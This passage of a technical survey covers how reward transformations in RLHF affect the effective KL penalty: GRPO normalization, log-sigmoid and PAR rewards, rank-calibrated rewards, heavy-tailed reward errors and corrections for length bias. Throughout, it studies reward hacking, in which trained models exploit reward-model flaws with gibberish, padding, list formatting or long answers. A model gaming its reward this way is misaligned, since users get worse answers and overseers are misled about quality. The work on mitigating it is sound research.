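Suppose a program divides by a positive number s to keep rewards on a convenient scale. If it divides the reward and then subtracts the penalty, the result for one response is

r/s − β log(π/π_ref)

By the earlier exchange between reward scale and β, the effective β is sβ. If the program subtracts the penalty first and divides the result, it gets

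[r − β log(π/π_ref)] / s

The effective β is still β, and for a single prompt only the step size changes.

Standard GRPO divides only the reward by the group's standard deviation and adds the KL penalty separately to the loss, so the effective β is β times the standard deviation. For rewards of 1 and 0 and a success rate of p, the standard deviation in a very large group is √(p(1 − p)). The effective β is therefore 0.5β when p is 50 percent and 0.14β when p is 2 percent. It is also 0.14β when p is 98 percent, so the division weakens the penalty as much on nearly solved prompts as on very hard ones.

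Small groups reduce this difference. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact standard deviation for a group of G responses with k correct:

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

They prove that GRPO's reward update is σ times the difference between the average update directions of the correct and the wrong responses. Averaging this over random groups gives the effective β for any group size:

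| Success rate | Effective β, very large groups | Effective β, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50β | 0.54β |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30β | 0.43β |
| 2% or 98% | 0.14β | 0.39β |

At a 2 percent success rate, about 85 percent of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so only the KL penalty acts on them. In a group with one correct answer, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.33, not 0.14. For hard prompts, 0.14 is therefore a poor estimate unless the groups are large.

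Dividing by the standard deviation also means that scaling the rewards no longer has the same effect as changing β. Doubling every reward doubles the standard deviation too, so GRPO's advantages stay the same. Rewards of 1 and 0, 1 and −1, or 0.01 and 0 all produce the same training, apart from the effect of any small constant that the program adds to the divisor. To give the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, an engineer has to lower β.

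### A divisor that moves during training

A fixed reward transformation assigns each response a number that stays the same throughout training. GRPO's division does not, because the standard deviation changes whenever the success rate does. In very large groups, the average gradient of its reward term is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 arcsin √p]

as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show. With a separate KL penalty, GRPO therefore maximizes 2 arcsin √p minus the penalty. The expected value of any fixed reward for right and wrong answers is a linear function of p, and 2 arcsin √p is not linear, so no such reward gives the same objective.

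The next table compares where training settles with an exact reverse-KL penalty and β = 0.5:

| Treatment of the reward | Success rate, starting from 50% | Success rate, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 88% | 13% |
| Division by the starting standard deviation, held fixed | 98% | 99.997% |
| Division by each group's own standard deviation, groups of 8 | 99.5% | 46% |

On the easier prompt, the standard deviation shrinks as the model improves, so the effective penalty keeps weakening. On the harder prompt, the standard deviation grows at first, and the penalty stops accuracy from rising past 46 percent. A calculation based on the starting standard deviation would predict almost perfect accuracy. With very large groups, the easier prompt would reach 100 percent, because the slope of 2 arcsin √p rises faster than that of the penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization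 for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when rewards are not divided by the standard deviation, either kind of KL penalty keeps the optimum below 100 percent.

Treating the divisor as fixed is a reasonable approximation when β is large and the model barely changes. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) uses this approximation to calculate the forward KL between the starting policy and the target. With undivided rewards, the leading term is p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the success rate, so the model changes most on prompts of medium difficulty. After division, the leading term is 1/(2β²) at every success rate.

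Experiments differ on how much dividing by the standard deviation matters. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 80-step runs with a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Removing the divisions by standard deviation and response length changed accuracy no more than changing the random seed did, but runs this short reveal little about where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines the endpoint, using a diversity bonus that depends on the other responses in the group. It predicts that dividing by the standard deviation moves the endpoint by up to 0.19, in one case from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695. That reward is unusual, but the result confirms that the division can change where training settles as well as how fast it gets there.

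An engineer who wants the same effective β on every prompt can omit the division, as Dr. GRPO does, or use one divisor for all prompts. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) divides by a running average of the standard deviations across questions. The results differed from those with GRPO's scaling by no more than the variation between seeds, but the system had no KL penalty, so the experiment did not test the effect of changing the effective β. With a penalty, the effective β would still change over time as the running average changed, but by the same factor for every prompt.

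### Putting the penalty inside GRPO's normalized reward

Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalization is a possible fix, since the division then applies to both terms, but training collapsed in all three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters) on which Yao, Wang and colleagues tried it. *UpSkill* (2026), a method for making a model's responses more varied, combines the terms in this order.

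They attribute the collapse to the arcsine objective, which is nonlinear, so including the penalty before normalization gives a different objective from subtracting it afterward. The two objectives do differ, but that does not explain why training should fail. In theory, including the penalty before normalization is better for anyone who wants the original KL-regularized objective, because normalization then divides both the reward and the penalty.

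A more likely cause is that the division cancels β when every response in a group earns the same reward. Suppose all four answers are wrong and their log-ratios, log(π/π_ref), are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Only the penalty then differs between them. After normalization, the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether β is 0.001 or 1. Making β smaller therefore doesn't weaken the penalty's effect in these groups, and on hard prompts most groups are like this.

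The same problem arises near the target policy, where the reward minus the KL term is nearly equal for every response. The standard deviation approaches zero there, so dividing by it magnifies the small remaining differences and the updates do not shrink as they should. *ARES* (2025) makes the related argument that including the penalty in the return makes GRPO's advantages noisier. Shah and colleagues avoided these problems because they put K1 in the reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Their success with K1 therefore does not contradict the collapse of the Qwen3 models.

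Yao, Wang and colleagues propose normalizing only the correctness reward, then subtracting at each token β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. This accounts for each token's effect on the penalty at later tokens, which a penalty in the loss omits. On the 2024 AIME problems, they measured how often at least one of 16 answers was correct. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 63.9 percent with their method, 51.3 percent with a conventional penalty in the loss and 53.1 percent with no penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with the conventional penalty, scoring 46.5 percent compared with 41.1 percent with their method. Because their method divides only the reward by the standard deviation, its effective β still varies with the success rate.

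## Clipping, squashing and ranking rewards

Engineers cap rewards, pass them through an S-shaped curve, or replace them with ranks. These functions never reverse the order of two responses, although a cap can make them tie. Because the functions are nonlinear, they change the effective β by different amounts at different reward levels, whereas dividing every reward by the same number changes it equally for all responses to a prompt.

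Keeping the ranking is not enough to keep the target policy, which depends on how far apart two rewards are and not just on which is higher. By the earlier subtraction test, a function of the reward leaves the target alone at a fixed β only if it adds a constant. For example, suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, their rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and β is 1. Four versions of the reward give these target probabilities:

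| Reward used in training | Best response | Second response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| r² | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| r capped at 2 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| log σ(r) | 0.408 | 0.377 | 0.214 |

Changing β cannot turn the first row into the last. The original rewards have gaps of 1 and 2 between neighboring responses, and changing β scales the effects of both gaps equally, so their ratio stays at one to two. The log-sigmoid function, log σ(r), shrinks the gaps to 0.08 and 0.57, a ratio of about one to seven.

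A function f multiplies the gap between two rewards close to r by roughly its slope, f′(r), so the effective β near r is β/f′(r). A function that flattens toward the top therefore strengthens the KL penalty among high-scoring responses, and one that steepens weakens it. Zhang and Ba use a function that steepens to convert forward-KL training into reverse-KL training. If a checker gives only two rewards, any strictly increasing function, including theirs, is equivalent to a change in β.

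A transformation can be meant to change the target, because differences between very high scores may not matter to people or because a reward model may be unreliable at those scores.

### A reward for beating a reference answer

Wang and colleagues derive their log-sigmoid reward from the distribution of responses they want. Let G be the event that a response is good. A model that gave only good responses, but otherwise kept the reference policy's proportions, would by Bayes' rule sample in proportion to π_ref(y|x) P(G|x,y). They add an exponent to control the strength of this preference:

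π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) P(G|x,y)^(1/β)

This is the target policy for the reward u(x,y) = log P(G|x,y).

They then define a good response as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference response, y_ref, to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that preference is σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)), so the reward is

u(x,y) = log σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref) )

With the raw reward and β = 1, the target policy's odds between two responses change by the ratio of their odds of beating the reference response. After the transformation, they change by the ratio of the probabilities themselves:

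| Chance of beating the reference response | Factor with raw rewards | Factor after transformation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 compared with 0.01 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 compared with 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 compared with 0.999 | 10.1 | 1.01 |

Wang and colleagues use the comparison in the last row to argue that raw rewards measure usefulness poorly. If the reference response is already good, people would see little difference between a response that beats it 99 percent of the time and one that beats it 99.9 percent of the time, and a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. Yet at β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 11 billion with the raw reward and 1.09 with the transformed reward.

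The slope of the log-sigmoid is 1 − p, where p is the chance of beating the reference response. If a response nearly always loses, the slope is close to 1 and the transformation barely changes differences in reward. If it wins 99 percent of the time, the slope is 0.01, so the effective β is 100 times larger. Training therefore concentrates on improving poor responses.

### Fixing the offset before bending the curve

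Preference data don't determine the constant that a reward model adds to the score of every response to a prompt. Without the subtraction of r(x,y_ref), this arbitrary constant affects how much the log-sigmoid compresses the gap between two responses. Rewards of 1 and 0 become −0.31 and −0.69, a gap of 0.38. If the reward model scores everything 3 points higher, the gap is only 0.03. At β = 0.5, the probability of the higher-scoring response relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.1 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. The subtraction removes the constant, so both cases give the same result.

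The ablations by Wang and colleagues fit this account. Subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid did not change performance, as expected when every reward for a prompt shifts by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction made the trained model worse.

The reference response also determines where the penalty starts to strengthen. If its reward is too high, nearly all responses fall on the straight part of the curve and the transformation has no effect. If it is too low, the transformed reward stops rising while responses are still poor. For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference reward was an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards for each prompt, based on 64 responses sampled from the model before reinforcement learning.

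The derivation also gives a rule for combining rewards. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and response, the probability that a response is good in both ways is the product of the two probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of the two transformed rewards. Suppose one response beats its reference 90 percent of the time on each measure, and another does so 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training on that sum would favor neither. The transformed sum favors the balanced response, which is 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8, times as likely to be good in both ways.

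Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the KL coefficient and compared models at equal divergence from the starting model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every divergence, as measured by two separate judge models. Models trained on it also relied less on shortcuts that the reward model scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

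The raw and transformed rewards need to be compared at equal KL divergence because the transformation weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty. For helpfulness, the KL coefficients ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward and from 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed one. If both had used the same coefficient, part of any improvement could have come from a stronger effective penalty.

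### Six treatments of one reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared many reward transformations at a single KL coefficient. They propose Preference As Reward (PAR), which applies the sigmoid itself, without the logarithm, to the difference from a reference reward. It then averages the result over several responses sampled from the reference policy:

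u(x,y) = average of σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref) )

This is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the response over one from the reference policy. It always lies between 0 and 1.

The main experiment in the paper's 2026 version trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. The reward model agreed with the dataset's preferences about 70 percent of the time on held-out examples. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. In the formulas, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards:

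| Treatment | Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50% | 899 |
| Raw | r | 0.10% | 2,008 |
| Standardized | (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped | r, limited to μ − s and μ + s | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | 47.56% | 1,556 |
| Min-max | (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 66.98% | 1,159 |
| PAR | average of σ(r − r_ref) | 70.81% | 1,207 |

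Training on the raw reward ruined the model's outputs. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the model produced a string of phrases about cosmic threads and celestial gardens, which the reward model scored highly. The standardized and clipped rewards did no better.

Clipping probably fails because its limits move. Between the limits, the clipped reward has a slope of 1, and the KL penalty is no stronger than with the raw reward. When the model finds responses with higher scores, the running mean rises and raises the upper limit, so further exploitation keeps earning more reward. In a separate test with a fixed ceiling on the raw reward, lowering the ceiling reduced reward hacking.

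The log-sigmoid did far better than the raw reward, as it did for Wang and colleagues, but it left the model slightly worse than before training. With a KL coefficient of 0.005, the slopes of the two sigmoid functions give these effective values of β, using one reference response for each:

| Chance of beating the reference response | Effective β, log-sigmoid | Effective β, PAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.056 |
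| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The functions behave alike for strong responses and differ for weak ones. But the experiment used an 85th-percentile reward as the reference for the log-sigmoid and ordinary samples for PAR. The same response was therefore less likely to beat the log-sigmoid's reference and was penalized less. That could explain some of the difference, since Fu and colleagues found that win rates tracked the reward model's predicted preference only up to about 0.8 and then dropped suddenly.

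Other tests support the need to fix the offset. A single reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, but a sigmoid with no reference did significantly worse. Subtracting the reference reward without a sigmoid also did much worse than PAR.

PAR slows reward hacking but does not always prevent it. When Fu and colleagues extended training to two passes, the min-max model deteriorated and the PAR model did not. But the PAR model also showed reward hacking late in training when they used Llama3-8B and a different dataset.

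### Could the effective β explain the gap?

Standardizing and min-max scaling are both linear when their statistics are fixed, so in theory each only changes the effective β. But their win rates were 0.03 and 66.98 percent, respectively.

The paper's settings allow a rough check of whether the penalty's strength could explain this, though the result is an inference from those settings, not a finding by Fu and colleagues. With a KL coefficient of 0.005, the effective β is 0.005s for the standardized reward, where s is the raw reward's standard deviation, and 0.005(r_max − r_min) for the min-max reward. The range of a large sample is several times its standard deviation, so min-max scaling gives the stronger penalty. If the standard deviation were 3 and the range 20, the effective β would be 0.005 for the raw reward, 0.015 for the standardized one and 0.1 for the min-max one.

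The statistics also change during training. The range between the running minimum and maximum can only widen, so the effective β under min-max scaling can only increase. When the model produces a response that scores outside the previous range, the penalty gets stronger. A running standard deviation can rise or fall, so scaling by it can move the effective β in either direction.

Several results support this explanation. Raising the KL coefficient for the raw reward from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate and lowered the reward model's score, so a stronger penalty alone helps. The PPO code includes the KL penalty in the token rewards and normalizes the advantages afterward. This rescales the reward and the penalty together, so it does not remove a difference in effective β. Under GRPO, which removes any linear rescaling, the raw and min-max runs had similar rewards throughout training.

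But effective β probably isn't the whole explanation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which is usually smaller than the standard deviation across all prompts. Its effective β should therefore have been lower than that of standardized PPO, yet Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO. The comparison isn't exact, because their GRPO program puts K3 in the loss. GRPO also has no critic, and the critic may have contributed to PPO's collapse. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make the critic hard to train, which could apply to the raw reward but not to the standardized one, whose values are usually small. All the critics started as copies of the reward model, so in the rescaled runs their initial predictions were on the wrong scale.

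The runs had not reached their target policies either. Even at β = 0.1, a raw reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds under the target policy by about 22,000, so the target policies would exploit the reward model heavily. The penalty must have acted mainly by slowing drift from the reference policy, and runs with equal effective β can drift differently. *Gradient Regularization* found such a difference when it compared reference resets with a lower β.

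A different effective β therefore plausibly explains much of the gap between the min-max reward and the other linear treatments, but it does not explain all of PAR's advantage. The raw reward with a KL coefficient of 0.1 reached a similar reward to PAR but had a lower win rate. No single β reproduces PAR's target, because PAR's penalty grows as a response gets further ahead of the reference.

PAR made much less difference under GRPO, where it was only slightly better than the raw reward near the end of training. It makes no difference to online DPO, which samples two responses and uses the reward model only to choose the better one, because PAR is strictly increasing and so never changes which response scores higher. Clipping can affect online DPO by turning a clear preference into a tie.

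### Replacing rewards with ranks

PAR depends on the reward model's scale, since doubling the rewards makes the sigmoid steeper. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes this dependence by replacing each reward with its rank among responses from the reference policy. This calibrated reward, u, is the probability that a new response from the reference policy scores lower, with a tie counting as half. PAR is a softer version of u, because it gives partial credit when two scores are close.

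Applying a strictly increasing function to the reward leaves every comparison, and therefore u, unchanged. So offsets, positive rescaling and strictly increasing squashing have no effect on the ranks when applied beforehand.

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the reference policy is correct with probability p. A correct answer then has u = 1 − p/2 and a wrong one has u = (1 − p)/2. The gap between them is one half for any p, compared with 1 for the raw reward, so calibration doubles the effective β on every prompt. In the first three-response example, with β = 0.5, the target probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.119 to 0.269.

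Calibrated rewards also give the objective a direct meaning. The average of u is the trained model's win rate against the reference policy, as the reward model judges it. Maximizing u minus the KL penalty thus gives the best win rate for a given divergence. Using log u as the reward gives a target proportional to π_ref(y|x) u^(1/β). If no two responses tie, generating N responses from the reference policy and keeping the best has the distribution

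N π_ref(y|x) u^(N−1)

At β = 1/(N − 1), the two are identical. For N = 4, that means β = 1/3.

Developers often use best-of-n sampling after training too, choosing the best of several responses. The model with the highest ordinary win rate may then not be the one whose best response wins most often. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the best model for this use is still the target policy for some transformed reward. Finding that reward exactly is usually impractical, so they look for a function of u that works well.

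For best-of-4 sampling, e^(10u) came close to the best function in the paper. With it, a rise in u from 0.9 to 1 increases the reward about 55 times as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, which suits a system that keeps only its best response. To defend against an attacker who tries a harmful request several times and keeps the worst response, the paper uses −e^(−10u), which is steepest at the lowest ranks.

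A simple simulation is enough to compare candidates for these functions, without training a language model for each one. This is because, when no responses tie, the win rate and the divergence from the reference policy depend only on β, N and the function of u, not on the reward model or the reference policy.

With PaLM 2 models, the method raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3 percent on helpfulness and 8 percent on summarization compared with the best alternative. It raised the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness by up to 5 percent. Without repeated sampling, calibrated rewards alone gave higher win rates than existing methods at a given divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched them on summarization.

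Estimating a rank takes extra computation because it requires sampling reference responses, and the researchers sampled 100 per prompt. By their error bound, there is a 95 percent probability that no estimate of u for that prompt is off by more than 0.136. Typical errors should be smaller, but an error of that size changes e^(10u) by a factor of about 3.9. A response that beats all 100 samples gets u = 1 however high its raw reward is, which also limits the benefit of extreme scores.

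Ranks also discard the size of a difference. If all responses to a prompt score within 0.001 of each other, calibration still spreads them from 0 to 1, as it does when the best and worst are far apart. If the small differences are only noise in the reward model, training will optimize for that noise.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

Extreme scores can make the KL penalty fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits a reward into true quality V plus an error X, and studies what happens when X has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of X exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Power laws such as t⁻³ are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

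If the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, they prove that some policy achieves any average reward, however high, with a divergence as close to zero as desired. The construction raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and leaves proportions otherwise unchanged. These responses add at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

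(c/t) log [ (c/t) / P(reward > t) ]

For a power law, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero. For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and cancels the shrinking factor. With c = 10, the divergences are:

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Divergence if P(reward > t) = t⁻³ | Divergence if P(reward > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
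| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The normalizing sum Z for a heavy-tailed reward is infinite at every β, so there is no target policy. A positive per-token offset can also make Z infinite, but a large enough β then restores the target policy.

If the measured reward is heavy-tailed because of errors and true quality is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the reference policy has almost the same average quality. The measured reward can then grow without limit while the responses get no better. Training might not find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow.

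They prove a more hopeful result for light tails. If errors and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the target policy's average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The highest rewards then come almost entirely from these mediocre responses, so selecting for higher rewards does not keep improving the answers.

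Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, but one test on random tokens was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the shape of the reward's distribution is only indirect evidence about its errors.

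A bounded reward such as PAR or a calibrated rank rules out this failure, as does the log-sigmoid, which never exceeds zero. The transformation has to be applied to each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing the average instead makes the problem worse. With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can bring the squashed average close to its maximum with almost no divergence, and it then gains almost nothing by improving its answers.

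Bounding the reward can also introduce error when extreme values matter. A stock-trading agent's profits are heavy-tailed, and its owner cares about the extreme gains and losses. If an engineer clips them, all losses beyond the limit receive the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to prefer a smaller one to a larger one.

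## Correcting a reward that favors long answers

Responses can grow longer during training because the reward scores long answers too highly, or because the optimizer lengthens them regardless of the reward, which can happen when the training code divides each response's loss by its length. These causes need different fixes, since correcting the loss leaves a biased reward in place and penalizing length only hides the problem in the loss.

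An engineer can check the reward without training by padding a set of responses without adding information and scoring both versions. If the padded versions score higher, the reward has a length bias. If responses get longer in a training run where every response earns the same reward, the optimizer is causing the increase.

### How reward models learn to prefer length

Reward models learn to favor long answers from the comparisons they are trained on. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer won in three datasets. It won 55.7 percent of the time in WebGPT, where people compared long-form answers, 59.6 percent in Stack, where votes on a technical forum determined the winner, and 63.1 percent in RLCD, a set of conversations with automatically generated preferences.

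Training under a KL penalty can magnify these small imbalances. Suppose a reward model had no information except which of two answers was longer. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the WebGPT comparisons would give the longer answer a reward advantage of log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. At a KL coefficient of 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, this advantage multiplies the longer answer's odds under the target policy by about 300.

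Reward models also learn length easily. Singhal and colleagues tracked a reward model's confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model had learned little from them. The pairs it ranked correctly with high confidence were mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred, and its most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

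Balancing the data by length helped only partly. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy dropped by seven to nine percentage points on all three datasets, although some of that loss may come from training on less data.

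### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues then trained Llama-7B models with PPO on each dataset. They sorted responses from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each bin. Improvement within a bin has little to do with length, so they attributed the rest of the gain to the shift toward longer responses.

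| Dataset | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after training | Share of reward gain due to length | Share with a KL coefficient of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 98% | 85% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 47% | 44% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 73% | 81% |

The 98 percent figure is the least certain because few WebGPT responses had similar lengths before and after training, which is why the researchers added the runs with a stronger KL penalty. The share on Stack may be lower because responses there were already close to the token limit.

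They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. In simulated human comparisons with the starting model, the resulting models won 56, 59 and 64 percent of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58, 58 and 63 percent for models trained with the learned rewards. Any preference the simulated judges have for long answers can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48 percent of the time, even though those responses were longer than the length-trained model's.

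Later work found the same bias in many other reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and score for a model trained on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, measured an average absolute rank correlation of 0.29 between the two across 33 reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO lengthened Qwen3-8B's chat answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while a method that rescales rewards within each group kept them at 1,178. The paper attributes the growth to reward hacking, though GRPO's own length bias could have contributed.

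Some recent reward models favor concise answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models chose the correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. An older DeBERTa model was right 83.7 percent of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5 percent when it was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B was right 56.2 percent of the time with verbose solutions and 81.2 percent with concise ones, and three models from the Skywork family also did better with concise solutions. On problems like these, a length penalty would make the newer models' bias worse, so engineers should measure the direction of the bias before correcting it.

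### A length penalty changes the objective

The most common correction subtracts λ|y| from the reward, where λ is the penalty per token. This is a per-token offset of −λ, so it changes the target policy, and the effect is exponential in length. It is justified as a correction only if the original reward was wrong and λ|y| estimates the error. If the measured reward is true quality plus b|y|, the corrected reward still contains (b − λ)|y|. The bias disappears when λ = b and reverses when λ > b.

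For example, suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to three answers. A brief answer has 20 tokens and a true quality of 0.6. A detailed one has 50 tokens and a quality of 1. A padded one has 100 tokens and a quality of 0.8, because it buries the same details in repetition. The reward model adds 0.01 per token, so it scores them 0.8, 1.5 and 1.8. With β = 0.1, the target policies are:

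| Penalty per token | Brief | Detailed | Padded | Average length | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 98 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 55 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.001 | 42 | 0.89 |
| 0.03 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 24 | 0.65 |

The correct penalty removes most of the padding and keeps the detail. A penalty of 0.03 removes all the padding but also most of the useful detail, and average quality is lower than with no correction. Average length keeps falling as the penalty increases, so an engineer who tracked only length would miss the drop in quality.

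In practice nobody knows the true bias, and it is difficult to estimate from scores because useful detail also makes answers longer. A straight line fitted to the three measured rewards has a slope of about 0.012, instead of the true 0.01, because the detailed answer is both longer and better than the brief one. A method that removes all correlation between reward and length will also remove some of the reward for real quality whenever longer answers are better on average.

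### Separate heads for length and quality

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) correct for length within the reward model. They give the model two output layers, called heads, and train the sum of their scores on human comparisons. Additional loss terms push one head's scores to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it, and a further term keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second head, which is meant to represent quality. The method assumes that true quality has no linear correlation with length across a batch of training data.

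On a set of human-rated conversations, this reduced Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. GPT-4 also rated policies trained on the quality head higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward that gave responses of similar length, including those trained with a length penalty. Eight student raters compared selected models at three response lengths and preferred ODIN's at each one.

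However, the quality head still ranked pairs correctly 82.4 percent of the time when people had preferred the longer answer and only 45.4 percent when they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model scored 86.8 and 39.3 percent. Part of the remaining gap may be legitimate, but preference data do not determine prompt offsets, and these could also hide a bias. A reward model can cancel the correlation with length across a batch by scoring all answers lower on prompts with long answers, while still favoring the longer answer to each prompt.

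### Local regression after training

Huang and colleagues correct a reward model's scores after it has been trained. They estimate the average reward at each response's length, using a regression that gives more weight to responses of similar length, and subtract that estimate from the response's score. This requires no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor. They assume that answers of different lengths are equally good on average, so they treat any difference in average reward between lengths as bias.

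The average absolute correlation with length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, while a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character lowered it to 0.21. The fixed penalty is less reliable because reward models use different scales, so the same coefficient can be too strong for one model and negligible for another. Combining the two corrections raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 percentage points.

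Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. The length-controlled win rate was about 9.5 points higher than with the original scores for Llama-3-8B and about 7 points higher for Gemma-2-9B. The simpler fixed penalty achieved much of this gain. In one Llama configuration, the win rate was 41.0 percent with the original reward, 48.4 percent with the fixed penalty and 50.5 percent with calibration.

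In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) later applied the calibration to five reward models and used each to choose the best of several responses. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average correlation between reward and length across all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. After calibration, length-controlled win rates fell for two models and rose for two others.

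Differences between prompts can make a reward look biased toward long answers when it isn't. Suppose one prompt has answers of 20 and 40 tokens that both score 0, and another has answers of 200 and 220 tokens that both score 3. The reward has no length bias within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points has a slope of about 0.016 per token. Subtracting that line from the reward gives the shorter answer to each prompt an advantage of 0.33, which at β = 0.1 makes it about 27 times as likely as the longer one. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting the line avoids this mistake.

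### Fitting a curve to the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, question whether the length bias is linear. They first train an ordinary reward model, which has the bias, and then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. Finally, they train the reward model to keep matching human preferences while removing any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, alternating training between the two networks.

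In their data, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A linear penalty can't match this shape. If the bias rises by 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and then stops, a penalty of 0.01 points per token subtracts 3 points from a 300-token answer whose bias is only 1 point.

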